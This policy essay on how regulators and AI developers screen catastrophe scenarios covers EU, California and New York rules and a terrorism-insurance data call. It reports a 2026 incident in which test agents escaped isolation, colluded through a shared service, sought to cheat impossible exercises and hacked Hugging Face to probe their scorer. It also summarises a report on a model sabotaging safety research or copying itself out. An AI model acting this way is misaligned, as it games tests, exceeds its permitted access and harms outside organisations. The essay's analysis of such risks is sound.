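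Five weeks before the decision, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil, overwhelming the clean-up effort. A law review article, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, calls the timing ironic. But the spill is a weak argument for the old rule, because tankers had run aground before and a large spill would easily have passed the credible-evidence test.

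Neither version of the regulation is still in force, though the National Environmental Policy Act itself is. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to propose repealing its regulations, and revoked an earlier order that the council had relied on for its authority to issue them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed them with effect from 11 April 2025, and the council's final rule of the same title (2026) confirmed this without changes on 8 January 2026. The repeal was based on energy policy and the council's legal powers, so it is not evidence that the 1986 test had failed.

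For AI, that test keeps improbable catastrophes on the list while giving a regulator grounds to refuse pure invention. But evidence about a new technology often arrives with the first accident, and until then a strict reviewer could call every unprecedented scenario conjecture. The severity of this problem depends largely on whether laboratory results and near misses count as credible evidence, or only harm that has already occurred.

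### How small omissions add up

Reviewers usually consider scenarios one at a time, which hides the combined effect of their decisions. If an AI developer drops 1,000 independent scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00995, or about 1% a year

Each exclusion looks reasonable on its own, but together the excluded scenarios would carry a risk of about 1% a year, ten times a risk threshold of 0.1% a year. Over ten years, their combined risk is almost 10%.

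A regulator could respond by limiting the combined probability of all the scenarios a developer leaves out, not just the probability of each one. If the threshold were 0.1% a year, the regulator might allow 0.01% for everything omitted. A developer that left out 1,000 scenarios would then have to show that they average no more than 1 in 10 million a year each. Few estimates about AI are anywhere near good enough to support such a claim, so the developer would have to keep more scenarios on the list and roughly estimate their probabilities.

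A limit on the total probability of all dropped scenarios also removes the incentive to split them. If the only rule is a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 for each scenario, an analyst can't drop a scenario with a chance of 1 in 1,000, but could divide it into 200 variants with a chance of 1 in 200,000 each and drop them all. A limit on the total would still count their combined chance of 1 in 1,000.

The 1% also assumes that the reviewers judged every scenario correctly. If they misjudged ten of the thousand, and those ten each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening per year, the combined risk doubles to about 2%. Mistakes may also come in groups. A developer might drop 300 scenarios because it believes its test systems have no way to reach the outside world. If the systems have even one way out, all 300 scenarios would have to be considered again.

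### The Hugging Face break-in

Filters based on history tend to exclude new kinds of events, because those events have no history. SaferAI's team mostly kept to familiar cyberattacks, even though its method listed novelty as a reason to keep a scenario and its experts had suggested AI agents as attackers. Murray and colleagues admitted the bias but judged that new kinds of attack would be a small part of the next year's risk. Such attacks are also hard to model because their baseline is zero, as Murray and colleagues note, and an analyst has no existing figure to scale up.

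In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, many after looking for ways to cheat on impossible exercises, and about 700 joined the attack. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

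A belief about mechanisms can be wrong without anyone noticing. "Isolated agents cannot coordinate" would have seemed a good reason to drop this scenario, but a shared service for installing software was enough to let the agents coordinate. Asking why an AI system would want to attack a company could also have misled a reviewer, because the attack required no hostility towards Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

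It is less clear that SaferAI's judgment was wrong. SaferAI was estimating a share of the total damage, and METR did not investigate the extent of the security breach. Cybercrime costs tens of billions of dollars a year, so even an alarming break-in could be a small part of the damage. SaferAI was also studying misuse by people, and it treats loss of control separately. An attack by a developer's own test agents falls between the two subjects, so each team could assume that the other was covering it.

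One event also doesn't establish a rate. Suppose one analyst had put the chance of such an attack within the year at 2% and another at 50%. The break-in shifts the odds by a factor of 25 in favour of the second estimate, which is strong evidence, but it doesn't show that 50% was right. Hindsight makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who rules out a thousand scenarios as unrealistic will eventually see one of them happen, and critics will pick that one. Analysts who ruled out this scenario have less of an excuse, because SaferAI's experts had named AI agents as possible attackers in advance.

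Any sensible screen would have rejected the exact story. Even Ajeya Cotra, an investigator who had studied AI risk for years, got the basic facts wrong at first. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls assuming that a few agents had escaped separately to steal the answers. She did not expect hundreds of agents to cooperate, or some to risk failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. Nobody could have put a useful probability on that sequence in 2025. A broader scenario, in which agents harm an outside company while cheating on a test, was much easier to defend because researchers had already seen AI models cheat on tests many times.

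Analysts now have more evidence for screening scenarios. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved across the major AI companies. Analysts should still read the accounts with some caution, because OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

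### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A low probability is a poor reason to drop a scenario if the harm is large enough, but taking this principle literally leads to trouble. Imagine that someone warns a regulator about an AI system that would kill all 8 billion people, and the regulator puts the chance at one in a trillion a year. The expected loss is 0.008 deaths a year, which hardly justifies a meeting. The author then adds that the disaster would also prevent the births of a quadrillion people in the distant future:

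1,000,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000 lives a year

The author made the scenario a priority just by writing down a larger number. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets a man's wallet by promising him ever larger rewards for it.

A fixed probability cut-off prevents Pascal's mugging, but any particular figure is arbitrary and the excluded risks still add up. A regulator could instead limit the harm it counts, for example to people now alive, but that is an ethical choice about future generations. The 1986 environmental test addresses the problem more directly because it requires evidence, and pure conjecture can support either side. If an AI system has a one in a trillion chance of destroying humanity, it might also have a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity from something else, and without evidence there is no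 reason to act on one possibility and ignore the other.

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are not tiny at all. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. Even at the minimum of about 800 million deaths, the expected loss is

0.003 × 800 million = 2.4 million lives

The previous section gave reasons to distrust figures like 0.3%, but a sceptic who thinks it is far too high still has to justify a lower number. Calling the argument a case of Pascal's mugging assumes that the probability is minute, which is the point in dispute.

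That leaves scenarios with enormous harm, a plausible mechanism and a probability that could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The Yucca Mountain rule on human intrusion is a good model for these, because the analyst assumes that the event happens and assesses how well the safeguards would cope. For example, a developer could assume that its test agents have reached the internet, and then time how long the staff take to notice. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A drill might have exposed that delay, and nobody would have had to agree on the probability of an escape before running it.

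### A procedure for dropping scenarios and reopening them

These rules and failures suggest a fairly simple procedure:

1. *Group the variants.* The analyst describes the broadest version of the scenario that keeps the same mechanism and harm, and screens that version.
2. *Record the reason.* The analyst chooses one of the four grounds, cites the evidence, and states the assumption that would have to fail for the scenario to matter.
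3. *Add to the total.* Each dropped scenario gets a rough probability, which goes into a running sum. If the ground is a missing mechanism, the probability must include the chance that the assumption is wrong.
4. *Get a second opinion.* Another reviewer judges the scenario before seeing the first analyst's reason. Dropping it requires both to agree.
5. *Set triggers.* The record lists events that would reopen the scenario, and a date on which the exclusion expires anyway.

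The second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, so an outsider is more useful than a close colleague. An insurer who would have to pay for a mistake might be more useful still. A company can also test its reviewers by hiding descriptions of real but little-known incidents among the invented scenarios and counting how many the reviewers reject as unrealistic. SaferAI ran a similar test with false estimates.

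The triggers should follow from the assumption. A developer screening scenarios in December 2025 might have written this record, which is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Agents in a test work together and attack an outside company |
| Ground | No workable mechanism |
| Assumption | Agents in separate test environments cannot communicate |
| Chance that the assumption fails within a year | 1% to 10% |
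| Triggers | Any message between agents; any new service that agents share; a similar incident at another company |
| Expiry | June 2026 |

The estimate alone should have kept the scenario on the list, since a 1% to 10% chance of losing the only barrier is far above any reasonable cut-off. Even if the developer had dropped the scenario, the first trigger would have applied well before the attack. Greenblatt reports that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. But a trigger works only if someone is looking for it, so the developer would also have needed to name a person to check for messages between agents.

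## What AI rules already require

Some developers already have a legal duty to assess severe risks from their models. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Developers who follow its official code must write risk scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of each harm, though they can give the estimate as a single word.

### A binding law and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms tied to the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, which correspond to the last two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, but it does not specify how to assess risk.

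A voluntary Code of Practice describes a method. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* copies the Code's part on systemic risks. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code that summer, but Meta refused.

The European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, and it focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way. Signing doesn't give complete protection, because the official text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law.

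Developers that have signed the Code may also withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, reviews the Code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any new version. If a future version required numerical probabilities, a developer could decline to sign it and comply with the Act's general duty instead.

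### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

A developer who follows the Code starts with a list of risks (Measure 2.1). Part of the list is compulsory. Every signatory has to analyse four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
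- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The developer draws up the rest of the list from five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights. It must consider past incidents and near misses, then decide which of the risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely.

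This is a form of screening without a probability cut-off, so a developer can't drop loss of control from its list by arguing that the chance is one in a billion. The requirement resembles the Yucca Mountain rule on human intrusion, except that the developer must analyse loss of control but needn't assume it happens.

The next step is to write scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). The measure is one sentence and requires scenarios that are "appropriate" in number and detail. The glossary defines these as scenarios in which a systemic risk "might materialise", and doesn't mention steps, starting conditions or common causes. Both a paragraph about criminals using a model to attack a hospital and a full event tree might satisfy the wording.

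Risk modelling (Measure 3.3) requires more. The chapter defines it as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, so the developer must explain how its model could lead to the harm. The developer must build on its scenarios and use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as being at the forefront of research and going beyond what developers generally accept as best practice.

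That term could make the Code stricter over time without anyone rewriting it. SaferAI has published a method for modelling cyberattacks step by step, so the AI Office could argue that a developer who offers only a few paragraphs on cyberattacks has fallen behind the state of the art. The developer could reply that SaferAI itself advised against using its exact numbers for decisions. The chapter names no modelling method, so the outcome would depend on which research the AI Office considers mature enough to require.

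### Estimating probability with a word

Measure 3.4 begins with an apparently firm duty: signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm". It then allows the estimate to be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and gives three examples of acceptable formats:

1. a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
2. a table in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
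3. a table in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

The first format doesn't show a probability at all, because one word has to cover both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose a developer rates three risks as "moderate" and has the following figures in mind, all of them invented:

| Risk | Score | Chance in a year | Damage if it happens | Expected loss |
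|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Moderate | 10% | €100 million | €10 million |
| Cyberattack | Moderate | 1% | €1 billion | €10 million |
| Biological attack | Moderate | 0.01% | €100 billion | €10 million |

The identical scores are defensible, since the expected losses are identical. But a regulator who saw only the scores would not know that one risk could cause a thousand times as much damage as another.

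Words also cause trouble later, because the developer has to decide whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable as well as each risk on its own. With numbers, it can combine them. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a year is

1 − (0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9999) = 0.109, or about 11%

and the chance of an event costing at least €1 billion is

1 − (0.99 × 0.9999) = 0.0101, or about 1%

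The developer has no comparable way to add three "moderate" ratings. It could call the total "moderate" or "high", and nobody could show that either was wrong.

The Code has good reason to accept words instead of numbers for some risks. Loss of control has no earlier human equivalent to count, and a developer forced to supply a percentage might make one up. The Code's preamble also recognises that scientific data may not yet permit a complete assessment. But the Code also accepts words for cyberattacks, on which banks, police forces and security companies have figures. A stricter rule could require numbers for the steps in a scenario that have a track record and let developers explain in words why they can't estimate the others.

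The Code pushes somewhat in that direction, because it also requires estimation methods to be state of the art. A developer might therefore use a permitted format and still break the rule, if it rated a risk "moderate" using a method far behind current research.

### What the AI Office gets to see

Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report. It must contain the estimates, the results of the risk modelling, the main assumptions about how people will use the model, and all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

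That comparison is close to an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce risk. But if it is given only in words, such as "critical without safeguards, moderate with them", a reader can't tell whether the safeguards removed half the risk or 99% of it.

The report must also explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report, much as a trigger would require it to reopen a dropped scenario. Near misses and serious incidents can also require an update, including those that involve a similar model from another company. For its most capable models, a developer normally has to update the report at least every six months.

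In separate reports to the AI Office on serious incidents, signatories must describe the chain of events that led to the harm, analyse the root cause, and include any related pattern of near misses. Over several years, these reports could help estimate some of the missing base rates for scenario steps, such as how often a particular safeguard fails. Regulators would also need to know how often the safeguard worked, which incident reports alone don't show.

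A developer could give the AI Office a full set of probabilities and publish none of them. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

### Deciding what is acceptable

The developer sets its own test for whether a risk is acceptable (Measure 4.1). For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also use other metrics, including risk estimates, but does not have to.

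The developer must make the estimate in Measure 3.4 but doesn't have to use it to set the tiers. The developer must also take the estimate into account in the final decision, though the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

The estimated damage can therefore rise while the tier stays the same. In the earlier fraud example, the loss depended on both the model's test score and the banks' telephone checks. A careful developer would still reconsider its decision, because the Code requires it to respond to new information.

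The drafters may have preferred capabilities because they are easier to measure than probabilities, and because leading developers already used capability thresholds, which probably made the Code easier to sign.

Developers have to include a safety margin when they apply their tiers. It should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that attackers might get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't specify its size. When a capability score defines the tier, the margin will usually be a number of test points, which doesn't show how much the margin reduces the probability of harm.

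The margin should also reflect the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This requirement is sensible but hard to meet with verbal estimates. If a developer gave 40 foreseeable incidents a 5% chance each and eight of them happened, instead of the expected two, it would know that its next margin should be wider. If it had called all 40 "unlikely", it could argue that eight out of 40 was consistent with that estimate.

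A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Some developers' safety policies include a marginal-risk clause, an exception for cases where a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

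These clauses reintroduce the problem of a drifting baseline. If every developer measures its added risk against the latest release, each can describe its contribution as marginal while the total risk keeps growing.

### Forecasting the next tier

The Code does require one kind of estimate that outsiders could check within a few years. Each signatory must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

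For example, a developer might give a 20% chance of passing its next cyber tier by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 80% by December 2028. This forecasts a capability rather than harm, but the AI Office will be able to check it against the developer's model tests as each date passes. After a dozen such forecasts from one company, the AI Office could calculate a Brier score to measure their accuracy. It couldn't score a vague range such as "within the next few years", and the Code doesn't say how narrow a range should be.

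Developers can also use these forecasts to decide when to start building safeguards. If safeguards against some danger take a year to build, a developer has to start before the model that needs them exists. The safety policy must describe in general terms the safeguards that each tier would require, so the AI Office can compare the forecast date with the work still to do.

The chapter allows developers to use "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, a group of developers that the AI Office chairs, discussed pooling their forecasts. The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision since, though developers don't strictly need one because the chapter already permits joint estimates. According to CADE, the taskforce's July meeting covered other safety topics, including how developers can learn from the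 way people use released models.

Pooled forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones. Pooling could also reduce a conflict of interest. A company that forecasts an early date may attract closer supervision, while a late date gives it a reason to postpone expensive safeguards. A single company would find it harder to shift the median of several companies' forecasts.

The main obstacle is that each developer defines its own tiers. One company's third cyber tier might cover models that can find unknown software flaws, while another's might cover models that can attack a power grid. The median of their forecast dates would not be a meaningful estimate for either capability. Developers would first have to agree on a common event, such as a model passing a particular test, and then each work out what that event implied for its own tiers. Rivals would also hesitate to reveal their training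 plans, so a neutral organiser might have to collect the forecasts privately and publish only the combined result.

Pooling also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as underestimating AI progress. The developers' agreement might then make a late date look more reliable than it is.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

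The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to assess systemic risks, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. Specialists need much longer to check a detailed risk model than a one-word rating such as "moderate", so a shortage of staff could limit how much the Commission asks for.

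The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects included protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring models after release. She did not mention estimates of probability.

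The Commission spoke more forcefully on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

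It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents, because the agents escaped from tests and were not acting for customers. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Code's preamble says developers should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it helps to implement, so signing it would not settle whether the Act applies.

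If the Commission has authority, the investigation could test the scenario requirement. Loss of control is on the compulsory list, so both companies should have written scenarios for it. Investigators could ask for the versions from before the attacks and check whether any of them described agents breaking into another company during a test. A missing scenario would not prove a breach of the Code, because the Code requires only an "appropriate" number, but it would show the AI Office what that wording had allowed a developer to leave out.

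### California, New York and Illinois

American states have asked for less detail but more public disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that under the act companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain ways to check it. One purpose of the act is to produce evidence for later laws.

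SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident also has to happen in one of a few ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
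- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

The definition sets a clear threshold for severity but gives no number for probability, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss is "material".

It also leaves out some large harms. If criminals used a model in 10,000 frauds that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit. Most of SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios would also fall outside the cyberattack category, because people direct the attacks. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the definition better, though it would count as a catastrophe only if it did enough damage.

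California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law doesn't require written scenarios or probability estimates. According to Singer and colleagues, as California implements the law it still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these frameworks should be, so the state could come to expect more than companies now provide.

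Another part of the law may discourage developers from publishing numerical risk estimates. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An estimate of "0.1% a year" is easier to challenge than a description of the risk as "low", especially if an internal document contains an estimate of 1%. The exception should protect an honest estimate, but a cautious company lawyer may not want to rely on it.

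New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill gave no figure for how much risk was reasonable, so someone would have had to decide that to apply the test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Singer and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it. The shared approach relies on companies disclosing how they manage risk and sets no limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

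### What developers publish

Two documents from February 2026 show how leading developers describe risk when they can choose the format. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 examines whether the model might secretly act against its users' interests. It describes specific scenarios, including the model deliberately doing poor work on safety research, planting hidden flaws that would help later models, and copying itself out of the company's control. For each one, Anthropic discusses what abilities the model would need and what might stop it. The report concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible".

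"Very low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The reasoning behind it is detailed enough for a critic to attack a particular step, which is a large part of the purpose of scenario analysis. But readers can't add up the risks from the different routes, or tell how much the total would change if one of the safeguards turned out to be weak. If a later report on a more capable model also concluded that the risk was "very low", readers would struggle to tell whether the risk had grown tenfold.

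According to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety policy and added safeguards. It did so as a precaution, because it lacked definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. This created a safety margin and let the company act before settling whether the model had reached the threshold. The rating describes what the model might be able to do, but gives no probability that someone will use it to cause a major attack, with or without the safeguards.

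## How a regulator could require probability estimates

None of the rules in Europe, California, New York or Illinois requires AI developers to estimate the probability of harm numerically. A regulator who wanted such estimates would have to decide who writes the scenarios, who estimates the probabilities, who checks the estimates, how much to publish, and what happens when an estimate is high. The US Treasury has already faced most of these choices because it has to plan for terrorist attacks that have never happened.

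### The terrorism insurance data call

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed a law that makes them offer the cover to businesses, and in return the government shares very large losses. US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains the split. Once the industry's losses pass $200 million, each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $2 billion in claims would pay

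$200 million + 0.2 × $1.8 billion = $560 million

and the government would pay $1.44 billion, some or all of which it would later recover through a surcharge on business insurance.

The US Treasury collects figures from insurers through an annual data call, which has included a hypothetical attack since 2017. US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a hijacked cargo plane exploding over a cluster of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while the same group disables a large cloud provider with a cyberattack. The Treasury specifies most of the details, including the damage to buildings at each distance, the number of workers killed, and how quickly the cloud service returns. Each insurer uses its own policies to estimate what it would lose. US Treasury's *Instructions for Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) 2026 Data Call* (2026) then requires the insurer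 to divide the total into six parts, according to whether customers, the insurer, private reinsurers or the government would pay.

Participation is compulsory, according to the US Treasury's official notice, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026). The smallest insurers are exempt, and other small insurers skip the hypothetical attack scenario. In 2026, the insurers that responded accounted for at least 99.7% of premiums among larger American insurers and at least 74.1% among small ones. A contractor collects the forms and gives the Treasury only combined or anonymous figures.

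The insurers put their losses from the Ashburn attack at about $14.6 billion, of which the government would initially pay $4.8 billion. Nearly $13 billion of the total came from the cloud failure caused by the cyberattack, about eight times as much as from the exploding plane. The previous year's scenario, set in Newark, New Jersey, came to $1.5 billion.

### An AI version, and the missing probability

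Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, also worked on the "dark speculation" model. They argue that the stories alone would help officials prepare countermeasures, and that insurers would add skill in estimating losses, which war games lack. They put the cost of the terrorism programme at $4 million to $7 million a year, which leaves out the insurers' own time. The Treasury estimates that the form for foreign insurers takes about 57 hours. If 700 insurers each spent that long, the total would be roughly 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person, which is still a small amount for a national exercise.

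Carpenter and his co-authors dispute that AI catastrophes are too strange or too large for insurers to estimate. They argue that the damage would often resemble damage insurers already study, whatever part AI played in causing it, and point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. Large losses are not an obstacle in themselves, since an earlier Treasury scenario about nuclear plants produced losses above $240 billion.

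Their claim that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears is much weaker. They expect underwriting discipline to play down the least plausible catastrophes, but the Treasury never asks insurers how likely its attack is. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, officials supply the scenario and insurers supply the damage, but nobody supplies the probability. If the Ashburn attack had a 1 in 100 chance each year, the expected insured loss would be $146 million a year. At 1 in a million, it would be $14,600. The insurers would report $14.6 billion in both cases, and they would likewise report the full loss from a very implausible AI disaster. A newspaper could then print that figure even though no underwriter had judged whether the disaster could happen.

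The exercise can correct exaggerated ideas about severity, and the Newark result may have done so. But in the dark speculation model, underwriters give less weight to far-fetched scenarios by estimating how often the event would occur, and the data call leaves out that step.

Insurance prices come closer to a probability, because an insurer who charges too little for a risk can expect to lose money. The US Treasury estimates that insurers earned about $77 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, reports in a comment to the Treasury, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), that the government certified no attacks under the federal terrorism insurance programme in that time. That record is little evidence of whether the price was right, because the nuclear scenario would have cost three times everything the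 insurers earned.

The Treasury does use probabilities elsewhere in the same report. For a ransomware attack on an email provider, its staff ran a computer model 10,000 times on a set of policies based on those of 23 small insurers. The average annual loss was $20.5 million, with a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding $51.6 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding $1.7 billion. This is the kind of risk curve Kaplan and Garrick recommended, though its probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions in the modelling software.

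Regulators could therefore also ask in an AI data call how likely it is that AI will contribute to *any* incident this costly in the next five years. The form would need to cover uninsured losses too. Otherwise, if every policy excluded AI, insurers could truthfully report zero losses from an AI disaster that cost the country $100 billion. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, finds that insurers have mostly not priced the risk from agents and that more policies now exclude it.

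### Who writes the scenarios

Because the Treasury gives every insurer the same scenario, it can add up their answers. But the total depends heavily on which event it picks, and the totals for Newark and Ashburn differ almost tenfold. The Treasury also tells every insurer to assume that the cloud service is fully restored within seven days, so if the repair actually took three weeks, all of their estimates would be too low.

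AI developers would have to write some of the scenarios themselves, since only they know what permissions their agents have and how their test systems connect. But they have little reason to volunteer scenarios that would embarrass them. A regulator could write a broad scenario, such as "agents in a test attack an outside company", and require each developer to work out the steps that could lead to it on its own systems. Outside researchers could propose other scenarios, and the developer would have to estimate the probability of each one or give a reason for dropping it.

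### Who makes the estimates

A developer knows its model best but also gains the most from a low risk estimate. No other single group knows enough to replace it, so it makes sense to divide the steps of a risk scenario among several groups. The developer could estimate how often its safeguards fail, police and security agencies could estimate how many people would attempt the crime, and insurers could estimate the damage. An expert panel could estimate any remaining steps.

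Compulsory liability insurance would produce estimates in a different way. Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that developers have a conflict of interest when they choose their own safety auditors, and that insurers would be putting their own capital behind their assessments. Suppose an insurer charges $5 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss and needs $1 million of that for costs and profit. The insurer is acting as if the yearly chance of the loss is at most

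$4 million / $1 billion = 0.4%

A regulator could work this out from the price without asking anyone for a probability.

Insurance prices reflect risk only up to the policy limit. An insurer whose liability stops at $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so its price contains no information about the larger one. Cyber insurance is also a discouraging precedent. FDD reports that insurers still rely mainly on what customers say about their own security, and that underwriting has not changed companies' behaviour as much as policymakers hoped. A flaw in widely used software can also bring claims from thousands of customers at once, and thousands of copies of one AI model would create the same problem.

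GovAI thinks insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For catastrophes, it suggests alternatives such as a government backstop or a fund through which developers insure one another. A backstop would make the cover affordable but the price less informative about the risk. In the terrorism example, the insurer bears only 28% of a $2 billion loss, so it has less reason to estimate the probability accurately.

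### Who checks them

Developers could pass a numerical limit by adjusting their assumptions, and nobody would have to tell an obvious lie. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 20% chance given the ones before, and the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year:

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 3.2 in 10,000

If the developer lowers every step to 15%, the total becomes

0.15⁵ = 0.000076, or 0.76 in 10,000

and the model passes. Reasonable experts could easily disagree about whether a step deserves 15% or 20%. A reviewer who looked at the steps one at a time might accept them all.

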